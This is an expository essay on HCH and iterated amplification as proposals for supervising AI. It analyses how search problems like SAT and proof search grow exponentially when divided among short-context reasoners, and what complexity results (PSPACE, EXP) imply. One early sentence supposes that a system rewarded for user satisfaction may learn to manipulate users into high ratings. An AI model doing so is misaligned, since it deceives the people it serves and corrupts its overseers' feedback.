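# The exponential cost of search when a problem is divided among reasoners with short contexts

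## HCH, iterated amplification and search problems

Several proposals for supervising advanced artificial intelligence rely on dividing a hard question among many reasoners, each of whom handles a small piece. The need for this arises because machine learning requires a training signal that separates good behaviour from bad. A program can provide that signal by scoring a game of Go, and a person can provide it by labelling a photograph. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) consider tasks for which neither a program nor a person can provide it, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. They call these tasks "beyond human scale". No single person can perform them, or take in enough of what the machine observed to judge how well it did. Long-run results would eventually reveal how well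 it did, but a machine learns very slowly from feedback that takes years to arrive. Short-term measures are available sooner but can go badly wrong. For example, a system rewarded for users' reported satisfaction may learn to manipulate them into giving high ratings.

The proposal borrows from the way organisations get round the limits of their members. Suppose someone must decide which of two designs for a city's transit system is better. One person asked for an immediate verdict would be guessing, but that person can ask others how useful each design is, what it costs and what might go wrong with it. Whoever gets the question about cost can ask separately about construction, maintenance and disruption, and whoever gets construction can look up comparable projects and ask how this one differs. Eventually the questions become ones that a competent person can answer in one sitting. The person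 at the top never reads the construction estimates and only weighs the answers that come back, which takes value judgements as well as facts. If this works at every level, a tree of ordinary people could judge a plan that none of them could judge alone, and a machine could learn from the tree's verdicts. Christiano and colleagues offer the transit case as an illustration and have not tested it. Their experiments used algorithmic puzzles, with a hand-written program in place of the person, and they say these experiments give no evidence about whether people can break up real tasks.

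### HCH

Paul Christiano had already described an idealised form of the tree in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), a post he first published in January 2016. In it, a person named Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on. HCH is a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". Each copy is a node of the tree that gets a question, may ask subquestions, and returns an answer. Christiano proposed HCH as the best way he knew to define "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, though he granted that it had plenty of problems.

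*A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought, a research organisation that studied how people with little context can solve problems together, starts with the question "What is 351 × 5019?" One way to answer it is for the top node to avoid long multiplication by asking for 300 × 5019 and 51 × 5019. The node that receives 300 × 5019 asks for 3 × 5019, and the node below it, which doesn't know about the 351, answers 15,057. The middle node appends two zeros and returns 1,505,700. The other branch returns 255,969, and the top node adds the two to get 1,761,669. A node's aggregator is the rule by which it turns the answers it receives into its own answer. Here the aggregator is addition at the top and appending zeros in the middle.

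Readers of the post asked how the process ever stops, since a perfect copy of a Hugh who consults the machine will consult it too. A commenter, Vaniver, replied that it depends on Hugh's policy. If Hugh passes each question on unchanged, the process goes on forever without doing any work, but if he answers what he can and splits only the rest into simpler questions, it seems likely to end. Christiano conceded that when the chain of questions never ends, the definition doesn't determine a single answer. Ought deals with this by giving each question a budget of calls to human workers, part of which a node can pass to each subquestion. HCH is the limiting case with no bound on the budget.

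Nobody knows how much such a tree could do. Another commenter, cousin_it, asked about a tree of ten levels in which each person has a day to think and can put ten questions to the level below. Christiano guessed that its ability was in the ballpark of "go from no calculus to general relativity", and added that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it objected that a day is too short even to get fluent with calculus, and asked what the people in the tree would typically be doing, but got no reply in the thread.

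### Why each node sees so little

The definition of HCH does not specify how long Hugh may think or how much he may read, but proposals built on it set tight limits on both. Ought, for example, gives each worker fifteen minutes. A node's context limit is the most text it can read and write while answering its question.

One reason to design for a low limit is that the material may be more than a person could read. Christiano and colleagues give the example of asking what the largest risks are in implementing a design described in a hundred-page document. Answering the question requires understanding the whole document, but dividing the question may not. They hope that a person can look at small parts of the document as needed and ask questions that depend on smaller and smaller portions of it, until each question depends only on an isolated fact.

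The other reason they give is that collecting data from people is slow and expensive. The scheme therefore trains a model to predict what the person would do, and uses the model for most of the work. The model only has to learn how someone picks a subquestion or combines a few answers, which should take far fewer examples than learning the whole task. In the puzzles it took tens of thousands of examples, where direct training took tens of millions, though Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more. This is an argument for small steps, and it supports short contexts only indirectly, because a step that depends on a hundred pages of reading is not a small step to learn.

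Ought also notes that if the part of the workspace a node sees has a fixed, finite size, the node's whole policy is finite too, and a system can store the response to a given view and reuse it whenever that view recurs. It adds that a low limit may protect the reader, because some inputs could make a person malfunction, and a tree might be able to examine such an input in pieces without any node seeing all of it. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, describes the same worry that a weirdly compelling argument might cause a group of well-meaning agents to "go insane". Christiano wants methods that shrink the set of inputs able to do this.

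Ought warns that when contexts are short, a large computation may fail even if every node responds sensibly to what it sees, because no node sees the whole computation.

### Weak and strong HCH

HCH has two versions, which differ in what nodes may send each other. In weak HCH, nodes exchange only short questions and answers. This is the original definition, and *Epistemology of HCH* notes that it was labelled "weak" only after Christiano had described a stronger variant. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* makes the restriction exact by modelling the person as an algorithm with limited running time, so every message is a finite string short enough for that algorithm to read. The restriction rules out some very simple tasks. For example, weak HCH cannot sort a list of a million items, because the list is too long to communicate to the first node.

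Strong HCH adds pointers. A pointer is a short label that stands for a stored object of any size, and the object can contain further pointers. In the multiplication example, a node might receive "What is #1 × #2?" and pass #1 to another node unopened, or open it and find 300. A node asked to summarise a book would see the first few sentences and a pointer to the rest. Strong HCH also allows dialogue, so a node can send a follow-up to a node it has already consulted. The context limit stays the same, so a node can hand an entire library to a subordinate but can still read only a page or so of it. Writers use the name HCH for either version, which can mislead readers who compare their claims. Christiano's guess about general relativity, for example, assumed pointers.

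### Iterated amplification

No one can run HCH, since the tree is infinite and perfect copies of Hugh do not exist. Iterated amplification is a way of training a model to approximate it. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines the basic form using Amp(M), the procedure in which a person answers a question with access to a model M. Training repeatedly teaches M to imitate Amp(M). At first M is useless and learns only what the person can answer unaided. The person can then use M to answer slightly harder questions, M learns those answers too, and so M approximates a deeper tree. The training step, which compresses the assisted person's answers into a single model, is called distillation. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* compares the cycle to two steps forward and one step back, and cautions that Christiano's full plan also includes inspecting the model's reasoning.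 If all goes well, the result approximates what Christiano and colleagues call "an exponentially large team of copies of H", where H is the human expert, without anyone assembling the team.

### Search problems

Some tasks suit the tree very well, such as adding a million numbers given a pointer to the list. The top node splits the list in half, asks a separate node to sum each half, and adds the two results. Those nodes do the same, and after twenty halvings every piece is a single number. The two halves together are as long as the original list, so a list twice as long takes about twice as many nodes. Every answer goes into the total, and no node needs to know about the numbers outside its piece.

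A search problem is different because its solution has to be found among many candidates, although anyone can check a given candidate.

The standard example is satisfiability, or SAT. A SAT problem consists of variables that can each be true or false and a set of clauses that must all hold. A tiny instance has variables x, y and z and three clauses: "x or y", "not x, or z", and "not x, or not z". There are eight possible assignments. If x is true, the second clause requires z to be true and the third requires it to be false, which rules out all four assignments with x true at once. If x is false, the first clause requires y to be true, and z can be either.

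Checking an assignment divides as easily as addition does, because separate nodes can each check one clause and another can confirm that they all hold. Finding a satisfying assignment is harder to divide. If a node splits the problem by asking "is there a solution with x true?" and "is there a solution with x false?", each subquestion has only one fewer open variable than the original, rather than half as many. The work on one of them may also be entirely wasted, as it is for the first one here.

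In an instance this small, a reader sees the waste immediately because all three clauses fit in one view. Problem size affects a person and a tree differently. A commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* points out that he can solve any SAT problem with fewer than ten clauses but cannot multiply a trillion numbers, even though complexity theory counts SAT as the harder kind of problem. A tree of people helps with the trillion numbers because it can divide them among its members, but it has no comparable way to divide a SAT problem with a thousand variables.

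The second example is finding a proof one step at a time, where each step may be a rule to apply or a lemma to aim for. Vaniver's comment under *Humans Consulting HCH* describes how such a problem passes down the tree. Hugh can't prove a conjecture, but sees that he could with lemmas A, B and C, so he asks for each. The copy of Hugh working on A is also stuck and asks for Aa, Ab and Ac. The copy given Aa finds a proof and sends it up. So far this looks like addition, in that the conjecture needs and uses all three lemmas.

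It looks like addition only because Hugh chose good lemmas. A might be false while the conjecture is true, or A might be true but harder to prove than the conjecture itself. Vaniver allows for this, since a node may return a disproof or report no progress. Hugh then has to try another route, such as lemmas P and Q, and perhaps another after that. A proof tree therefore mixes lemmas that are all needed with alternative routes of which only one has to succeed, and these alternatives make it a search. Checking a finished proof takes little work, because a node can verify that a line follows from earlier ones without knowing how anyone thought of it.

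People who are good at searching leave most candidates untried. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* retells a story in which the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan is given a puzzle. On a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, the house numbers to the left of house x have the same sum as those to its right. If n is between 50 and 500, what are n and x? A solver could quickly check each of the 451 possible values of n and find that the answer is house 204 on a street of 288. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction that solved the whole class of such problems, and explained that he had known the answer was a continued fraction the minute he heard the question. According to the post, explicit verbal reasoning can verify results like his but probably can't reproduce the intuitions that led him to them.

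Pruning a branch means leaving it unexplored because something indicates that it holds no solution. A node in HCH that has just fixed one variable or picked one lemma sees little beyond its own question. Its branch may be hopeless because of clauses it has never read, or for reasons that only years of mathematical experience would reveal and no short message could convey. If the tree must branch over candidates, what keeps it from growing exponentially, and which node would know which branches to skip?

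## How branching over candidates makes the tree grow

Suppose a solution consists of L successive choices, each with b candidates. A proof might need L steps, for example, with b plausible rules or lemmas at each step. If nothing indicates which candidates are wrong, the simplest strategy is to try them all. The top node takes each candidate for the first choice and asks a separate node whether any solution begins that way. Each of those nodes does the same with the next choice. The first choice produces b nodes, the second b × b, and the last b^L, where b is the tree's branching factor. Each of the b^L leaves holds one complete candidate solution to check.

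Even 20 candidates at each of 10 choices give a tree with 20^10 leaves, or about 10^13. If everyone alive worked on the leaves, spending on each the fifteen minutes that Ought gives a worker, each person would need about 300 hours. An eleventh choice would raise that to about 6,000 hours, and a twelfth to about 125,000, or fourteen years of nonstop work. If the problem has only one solution, the search through the ten-choice tree is for a single path of eleven nodes from the top to the right leaf.

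### What one node sees

Each node's context can stay short even when the tree is very large. A node reads the goal and the steps chosen so far, then lists the candidates for the next step. If each of these takes one line, the node making the tenth choice has 30 lines in its context: the goal, nine steps and twenty candidates. It then writes a question for each candidate, which must repeat the goal and the nine steps because the node receiving it sees nothing else. At 11 lines each, the twenty questions add 220 lines. Each answer is either a solution or a report that there is none, and the node's aggregator sends any solution it receives to the parent node.

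The whole job fits in a few pages. Doubling the chain to twenty choices raises the number of lines from 250 to 460, but it squares the number of leaves, to about 10^26. A low context limit therefore doesn't stop the tree from growing exponentially. This is an example of Ought's warning about short contexts.

The estimate assumes that the goal is short. In a SAT problem with a thousand variables, the clauses alone may be too long for a node to read, so nodes would have to pass a pointer to them, as strong HCH allows.

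### Depth and total work

A tree's depth is its number of levels, its width is the number of nodes on its largest level, and its total work is the number of nodes in all. HCH doesn't limit the number of copies, so all the nodes on a level can work at the same time. The questions then reach the leaves after ten rounds, and the answers need another ten to return to the root. At fifteen minutes a round, searching ten trillion candidates takes five hours.

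The tree still has more than 10^13 nodes. Each level is twenty times as large as the one above it, so the leaves make up 95 percent of the tree, and its width nearly equals the total work. One reasoner could do the search alone by following a branch to the bottom, backing up and taking the next one. It would need to remember only the current path, but it would have to make more than 10^13 visits one after another. Working in parallel takes less time but more reasoners, and the total work stays the same. Whether a tree of reasoners could solve a search problem quickly therefore depends on whether we count rounds or nodes.

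The number of leaves depends much more on the length of the chain than on the number of candidates. Halving the candidates to ten divides the number of leaves by about a thousand, while halving the chain to five choices reduces it to only 3.2 million. A good intermediate goal is therefore valuable. If the top node could identify the right halfway point, it could assign the two halves to separate nodes, and the two searches together would have 6.4 million leaves. Even if it had to guess, searching both halves for every halfway point on a list would produce fewer leaves than the original search as long as the list had fewer than 1.6 million entries.

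### Proofs as alternatives and requirements

Lemmas are intermediate goals of this kind, and programs that search for proofs work on trees with the same structure as Vaniver's. *Aristotle* (2025) describes a system for proving theorems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. In its trees, the alternatives are the steps available for a goal, and the requirements are the subgoals that a step leaves to be proved. Under the definitions in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (2022), a step is hopeless if any of its subgoals is hopeless, but a goal that the search has expanded is hopeless only when every step available for it is hopeless.

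Suppose each goal has 20 candidate steps, each step leaves 2 subgoals, and the proof is 4 levels deep. Every goal then leads to 40 subgoals, so the search has 40^4 = 2,560,000 leaf goals. The finished proof uses only one step per goal, so it has 2^4 = 16 leaf goals. The search has 20^4 = 160,000 times as many because it includes all 20 candidate steps for every goal.

Dividing the problem makes the search much smaller. The finished proof contains fifteen steps, in levels of one, two, four and eight from the top down. If a node had to choose them all as a single chain, there would be 20^15 leaves, or about 3 × 10^19. The tree of subgoals covers the same combinations with 2.56 million leaves, because a node working on one subgoal can ignore how the others are proved.

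That saving depends on the subgoals being independent, which they sometimes aren't. *Nazrin* (2026), on automating proofs in the proof assistant Lean, describes "metavariable coupling", in which the goals of a proof interfere with one another. A metavariable is a placeholder for something the proof has not yet settled. Suppose the goal is to show that some number is both even and prime. One node gets "find an even number" and returns 4, and another gets "find a prime" and returns 7. Each answer is correct for its subgoal, but neither number meets both conditions, so there is still no proof. The parent can avoid this by picking the number before it splits the goal, but that adds another choice among candidates.

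These counts also treat every subgoal as new. When subgoals repeat, memoization, which stores answers for reuse, can make a tree much smaller. *HOList* (2019), an earlier system for machine-learned theorem proving, relied on sharing repeated subgoals.

The order of work also affects how much searching is needed. The *Aristotle* system picks the most promising step and then tries the hardest of its subgoals first, so that a hopeless step fails before the system has worked on the easier ones. It can also try to prove the negation of a goal, and if it succeeds, it can close that branch with certainty. A tree that runs everything in parallel loses much of the benefit of this ordering, because other nodes are already working on the easy subgoals by the time the hard one fails.

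### What pruning saves and what it risks

Most pruning relies on a heuristic, which is knowledge that ranks or excludes candidates without exploring them fully, so it is less certain than a disproof. *Searching State Space*, a set of Temple University lecture notes, contrasts blind search with search guided by hints about which branch to take, "though they can be wrong".

If a heuristic ranks the 20 candidates at every node and keeps the best 2, the tree for the chain of ten choices shrinks from 10^13 leaves to 2^10 = 1,024. In the proof search, each goal leads to 4 subgoals rather than 40, so there are 4^4 = 256 leaf goals. Ranking adds little computation, since the chain's tree has 1,023 choice nodes with about 20,000 candidates in total.

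But the search can now miss the solution. If the right step survives each cut with probability 0.95, it survives all ten with probability 0.95^10, or about 0.60. The proof search is only four levels deep, but all fifteen steps of the finished proof have to survive, so its chance is lower, at 0.95^15, or about 0.46.

Both figures assume that each point has only one right step and that errors at different cuts are independent. The search is more likely to succeed if the problem has several solutions. If the errors cluster, so that the heuristic is nearly always right on familiar problems and nearly always wrong on unfamiliar ones, the overall success rate could come close to 0.95, but running the search again would not fix the failures. Failures are also hard to detect, because the search returns "none found" both when it has cut the right branch and when the problem has no solution.

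Keeping more candidates at each node lowers the chance of losing the right step but makes the tree larger. The balance between the two depends on the heuristic. The table below assumes that the chance of losing the right step is 0.20 when a node keeps one candidate, and that each extra candidate cuts it to a quarter of its previous value. This rate is invented, but it is consistent with the 0.95 above.

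| Candidates kept | Right step survives one cut | Leaves in the chain | Chain succeeds | Leaf goals in the proof search | Proof search succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.11 | 16 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1,024 | 0.60 | 256 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.9875 | 59,049 | 0.88 | 1,296 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.9969 | 1,048,576 | 0.97 | 4,096 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.9992 | 9,765,625 | 0.99 | 10,000 | 0.99 |
| 20 (all) | 1 | about 10^13 | 1 | 2,560,000 | 1 |

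Going from two candidates to three multiplies the number of leaves by 58 in the chain but by only 5 in the proof search, because the proof search is shallower. Keeping extra candidates as a precaution therefore enlarges a deep tree by a much greater factor than a shallow one.

The number of candidates kept can vary from one position to the next. Zawalski, Góral and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Hierarchical Search for Combinatorial Reasoning Problems?*, trained programs to solve the Rubik's Cube by best-first search, which always continues from the most promising position found so far. When the training solutions all came from one method, the search worked best if it kept just enough moves for the program's combined confidence in them to pass 70 percent. Always keeping the top two moves did far worse. In another experiment, they listed every move 100 times, which added no new options,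 and ordinary search solved fewer than 30 percent of cubes. Programs that instead proposed a position several moves ahead and worked towards it did about as well as on the normal cube. With the normal list of moves and clean training data, however, ordinary search was just as good as these programs.

Pruning to a fixed number of candidates also leaves the growth exponential, unless that number is one. With a hundred choices instead of ten, keeping two candidates at each gives 2^100 leaves, or about 10^30. If the correct candidate survives each pruning with probability 0.95, the search succeeds less than 1 percent of the time. Keeping one candidate at each node stops the growth, but the heuristic's first pick would have to be right 99.5 percent of the time for the search to succeed 60 percent of the time over a hundred choices.

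### What is proved and what is conjectured

The counts so far apply only to particular strategies. A tree that tries everything has b^L leaves, but a cleverer strategy might solve the same problem with much less work. For SAT with n variables, trying everything means checking 2^n assignments. No one has proved that an efficient method is impossible. Such a proof would settle whether P equals NP, which Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* described in December 2026 as still open.

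For a quarter of a century, researchers who wanted a sharper statement assumed the exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. Under this hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which no clause has more than three parts, needs at least 2^(cn) time in the worst case, where n is the number of variables and c is a positive constant that is the same for every algorithm. A better algorithm might make the exponent smaller, but it would still grow in proportion to n.

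The exponential time hypothesis is probably false. In October 2026 OpenAI and then Anthropic released proofs that 3-SAT can be solved faster than the hypothesis allows. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow had not verified the proof, but wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast". OpenAI also produced a proof of a slightly weaker bound in Lean, which checks proofs mechanically. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams agreed to lead a review, and according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* they warned that no one should take their participation as certification. Of the papers from November, *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* by Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) treats the refutation as established, while *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times*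 (2026) still refers to it as a claim.

The new algorithms do not branch over assignments and prune. Anthropic's algorithm, for example, turns counting solutions into one huge algebraic sum and rearranges the sum so that its parts take less computation. This illustrates why b^L measures only the work that branching takes, and the problem itself may require less.

The improvement is very slight. The new running time is about 2^(c × n × log log n / √log n), where c is a constant. The factor log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. With logarithms to base 2, it is 1.05 for a thousand variables, 0.97 for a million and 0.66 for 2^100. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) calculates that, for formulas with as many clauses as variables, Anthropic's algorithm would overtake the best older ones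 at about 2^420 clauses, even with Majdoddin's improvements to the method. The observable universe has roughly 2^266 atoms. The paper is a single-author preprint written with the help of Anthropic's models, but it also reports that both companies' papers state plainly that their algorithms are not meant for use.

A weaker conjecture has replaced the old one. Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed the Satisfiability Hypothesis in 1990, and Brunner and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^c) for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99. The new algorithms don't come close to refuting it. It also remains open whether any algorithm for SAT with clauses of any length can improve on 2^n by a constant factor in the exponent. The conjecture that none can is the closest current one to the claim that exhaustive search is optimal.

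Other search problems may be harder to speed up than 3-SAT. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026) shows that the new algorithms give some saving for any computation that guesses a solution and checks it. But the saving is relative to the total number of steps, including the checking, and that total can far exceed the number of choices. According to Fortnow, the algorithms offer nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through n places and still takes about 2^n time. *Monotone Local Search* attributes a similar difficulty to conditions on the whole solution, such as a requirement that a chosen set of points in a network be connected. The natural way to write that requirement as a SAT problem takes on the order of n log n variables, and the extra variables cancel the gain.

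One of these problems has the same form as the chain at the start of this section. A network has k rows of k points, and the task is to choose one point from each row so that every two chosen points are linked. There are k choices with k candidates each, so trying everything means checking k^k combinations. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) notes that the reported 3-SAT algorithms are not known to give a substantially better exponent for this problem in general.

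### Hard in the worst case, easy in practice

All of these conjectures are about worst cases. If they are true, every algorithm is slow on some inputs, but those inputs may be nothing like the ones people care about. *Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance* (2017) reports that SAT solvers routinely handle real problems with millions of variables. Engineers used such solvers to validate parts of Intel's Core i7 processor, according to *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* (2012), even though the same kind of solver needs exponential time on random formulas.

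The travelling salesman problem provides another example. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. The number of possible routes has about 99,000 digits, and 2^n, the running time of the best general algorithms, has more than 7,500. Yet by May 2004 researchers had proved that no shorter route exists, using the equivalent of about 85 years on one processor, as Eurasia Review recounts. Helsgaun's route did not change in those fourteen months, so all the extra work went into ruling out the alternatives. A tree of reasoners faces the same asymmetry, because it can answer yes once it finds one good path but must account for every branch before it can reliably answer no.

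Researchers only partly understand why these cases are easy. *An Atypical Survey* argues that formulas from industry must come from a restricted and highly structured subset of all formulas. One popular proposal was that their variables fall into communities with few links between them. *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (Mull, Fremont and Seshia, 2016) showed that this cannot be the whole explanation, because SAT stays just as hard in the worst case when formulas have good community structure, and random formulas built to have it can still be too hard for the solvers. So nobody can tell from the size of the full tree, or from one obvious feature of the problem, whether a search will be manageable. The solvers also hold the whole formula in memory while deciding what to skip, which a node with a short context cannot do.

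## The view that a short context is no obstacle in principle

A SAT solver needs far more memory than one node's context can hold, but like any program, it reads and changes only a little of that memory at each step. If nodes could carry out these steps, and could ask other nodes what any part of the memory contained, a tree of short contexts could run the whole solver, including its pruning. This is the strongest reason to think that short contexts do not limit what a tree can solve, and complexity theory makes it precise.

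### What it means to access a complexity class

A complexity class groups yes-or-no problems by how much time or memory a computer needs as the input length, n, grows. P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. PSPACE limits memory in the same way but doesn't limit time. SAT is in PSPACE because a program can try assignments one at a time, reusing the same small amount of memory. EXP allows exponential time, up to 2^(n^k) for some fixed k.

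PSPACE includes all of P, because a program can't fill more memory than it has time to write to. EXP includes all of PSPACE, because a program with limited memory can pass through only exponentially many configurations before it repeats one. Mathematicians have proved that EXP is larger than P. They believe PSPACE lies strictly between the two, but nobody has proved it.

In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger uses these classes to compare proposals for supervising AI. He replaces the person with an algorithm that can solve exactly the problems in P. Amplification accesses a class if, for every problem in the class, the person has some strategy under which any optimally trained model M always answers correctly. An optimal M gives exactly the answer the assisted person would give, so it behaves like HCH.

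The person does not need to be able to check M's answer, as long as the answer must be right if M is optimal. The definition also doesn't limit how long M may run. When a commenter asked about this, Hubinger confirmed that M might need exponential time.

### Trees, relays and PSPACE

A tree with polynomially many levels can solve every problem in PSPACE. Consider statements such as "for every x there is a y such that x and y differ", where each variable is true or false. The top node gives one node the case where x is true and another the case where x is false, and answers yes only if both answer yes. Each of those nodes tries both values of y and answers yes if either works. A longer statement works the same way, with one level per variable, and each node combines the answers below it with "and" or "or". Deciding such statements is as hard as any problem in PSPACE, because a fast procedure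 can translate every PSPACE problem into one of them.

Such a tree also can't solve anything outside PSPACE, provided that each context is polynomially long. A single machine could explore the tree branch by branch, and the current path is only a polynomial number of short contexts. (Debate, in which two models argue before a human judge, reaches the same class.)

Hubinger's own proof for PSPACE uses a relay instead of a branching tree. The relay simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which has a tape divided into cells, a head over one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. Given the machine's current state and the symbol under the head, a rule determines what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. Each node in the relay receives the entire tape, carries out one step, and passes the result to the next node. When the machine stops,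 the nodes pass its answer back to the start. Each node's task is trivial, but the relay needs one level for every step of the run, which can mean exponentially many levels.

The relay works only if the whole tape fits into a question. Strong HCH removes this restriction because nodes can store the tape as a chain of pointers, so each node opens only the part around the head, however long the rest is. Hubinger concludes that strong HCH can decide every problem a computer can decide at all.

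### Asking about the past of a long computation

Weak HCH has no pointers, so its nodes cannot pass along the exponentially long tape that a machine can fill in exponential time. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* therefore claimed only that weak HCH reaches PSPACE. A commenter then sketched a way to reach EXP, in which nodes ask what the machine was doing at an earlier time instead of passing the tape along. Hubinger replied that he was already preparing a proof of this kind, and he published it in July 2020.

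His nodes ask two kinds of question about a fixed machine and input:

- What state was the machine in at step i, and what symbol was under its head?
- At step i, what symbol stood j cells to the right of the head? (A negative j means to the left.)

Suppose the machine adds one to a binary number. It starts at the rightmost digit in a state called "carry". If it reads a 1 in this state, it writes a 0, moves left and stays in "carry". If it reads a 0, it writes a 1 and stops. Given 1011 (eleven), it produces 1010 and moves to the third digit from the left, then produces 1000 and moves to the second. It writes a 1 there, which gives 1100 (twelve), and stops.

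A node receives the question "What were the state and symbol at step 2?" It asks about step 1 and learns that the machine was in "carry" with a 1 under its head. It also asks for the two neighbouring symbols at step 1, and both are 0. The rule for "carry" and 1 moves the head left, so the 0 on the left is now under the head. The node answers "carry, 0" without having seen the tape.

A question about another cell works in a similar way. To find the symbol two cells to the right of the head at step 2, a node first asks for the state and symbol at step 1. From these it works out that the head then moved one cell left, so the cell in question was one cell to the right at step 1. It asks about that cell and passes on the answer. If the cell is the one that the head has just left, the node needs no further question, because the rule specifies what the machine wrote there. (Hubinger's text returns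 the old symbol in this case, a slip that is easy to correct.)

Each question leads to questions about the step before, down to step 0, which a node can answer directly. The top node calculates an upper limit on the machine's running time and asks for the state at that step. It doesn't need to know when the machine will stop, because a machine that has accepted or rejected stays as it is.

The questions stay short because a number can be exponentially larger than the space needed to write it. In a run of 10^30 steps, the step numbers have at most 31 digits, and so does the offset j, which can't exceed the number of steps. Each node reads the problem, one or two such numbers and a few one-word answers. Weak HCH can therefore run any exponentially long computation without pointers, and no node holds more than a tiny part of the machine's memory.

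### The same result for language models

Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, prove a similar theorem about language models. Their recursive model is a language model that can call itself. Each call opens a fresh context containing only a subtask, and the system stores the parent context until the call returns. When the model finishes the subtask, it returns an answer to the parent context, and the system discards the intermediate work. This resembles weak HCH, except that the calls happen one at a time.

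The paper distinguishes global space, the combined length of the active context and all those waiting, from local space, the length of the longest single context. Local space corresponds to a node's context limit. Theorem 1 states that if S(n) is at least n, a recursive model with local space proportional to S(n) can solve every problem that a Turing machine can solve in time 2^(O(S(n))), where O(S(n)) means at most a constant multiple of S(n). Each context in the construction holds the input plus a number of extra tokens proportional to the logarithm of the running time, just as 31 digits are enough to count 10^30 steps.

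Hubinger assumed a person who could follow any polynomial-time strategy. Yang and colleagues show that a fixed transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, can do the work of every node. They prove that such a network exists, but not that training would find it. Hubinger proved only lower bounds on what the method can do, while Yang and colleagues also prove an upper bound. No system of recursive calls with contexts of that length can go beyond exponential time, however elaborate the program that manages the calls, unless its tools can exceed that limit themselves.

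The gain comes from the depth of recursion. A model that writes everything into one growing context can solve only problems in P if the context is polynomially long. Summarization, in which the model periodically replaces its notes with a shorter version, raises this limit to PSPACE, and so does recursion to a fixed depth. Yang and colleagues prove that neither can go beyond PSPACE. A system whose subagents can't call their own subagents therefore gains nothing in principle over one model that summarizes its notes.

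| Arrangement, with contexts of polynomial length | Problems it can solve |
|---|---|
| One context that only grows | P |
| One context with summarization | PSPACE |
| Recursion to a fixed depth | PSPACE |
| Tree with polynomially many levels | PSPACE |
| Weak HCH, or recursion to any depth | EXP |
| Strong HCH | Every problem that a computer can decide |

The paper's abstract presents deep recursion as strictly stronger than any method that uses only a single sequence. That is probably true, but it depends on the unproved assumption that EXP is larger than PSPACE.

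Exhaustive search doesn't need the extra power of deep recursion, because it fits in PSPACE. Deep recursion helps with the programs that matter for pruning, whose memory outgrows a single context. An example is a solver that records why earlier branches failed.

In all these results, the contexts are short compared with the computation but at least as long as the input. Each of Hubinger's questions contains the whole problem, and Theorem 1 requires S(n) to be at least n. Yang and colleagues point out that recursion can't make a context shorter than the input a call has to read, so recursion alone doesn't help find one fact hidden in a long text. The results without pointers therefore don't cover a SAT problem whose clauses are too long for one node to read.

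### Counting the calls

None of the definitions so far count how many questions are asked. This omission matters a lot in Hubinger's construction, because its nodes ask the same questions repeatedly.

Let A(i) be the largest number of nodes needed to answer a question about the state and symbol at step i, including the node that receives it. Let B(i) be the same for a question about a cell at some distance from the head. A state question leads to one state question and two cell questions about the previous step. A cell question leads to at most one of each. So:

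A(i) = 1 + A(i−1) + 2B(i−1)

B(i) = 1 + A(i−1) + B(i−1)

At step 0 a node answers directly, so A(0) = B(0) = 1. This gives A(1) = 4, A(2) = 11 and A(3) = 28, and each further step multiplies the total by about 2.4. For a run of only 20 steps, A(20) is 93,222,357.

Most of these 93 million questions are repeats. The offset changes by at most one cell per step, so only the head's own cell matters at step 20, three cells matter at step 19, and at most 41 matter at step 0. Adding the odd numbers from 1 to 41 gives 441 distinct questions, and the reasoners in the tree answer each one more than 200,000 times on average.

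| Steps in the run | Nodes if every question is answered afresh (at most) | Distinct questions (at most) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13,859 | 121 |
| 20 | 93 million | 441 |
| 40 | 4.2 × 10^15 | 1,681 |
| 100 | 3.9 × 10^38 | 10,201 |
| 1,000 | about 10^383 | about 1 million |

A thousand steps is a very short computation. An exponential-time problem may need 2^n steps, and the tree then has on the order of 2.4^(2^n) nodes, which is doubly exponential in n. Yang and colleagues find the same kind of growth in their own construction, where the bound on the number of calls quadruples with each step, so the total is doubly exponential in the length of the context.

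For exhaustive search, this is far worse than plain branching. With 30 variables, a tree that branches on each variable has about a billion leaves. A Turing machine that tries every assignment needs at least a billion steps, and if weak HCH simulates it by asking about earlier steps, the bound on the number of nodes has more than 400 million digits.

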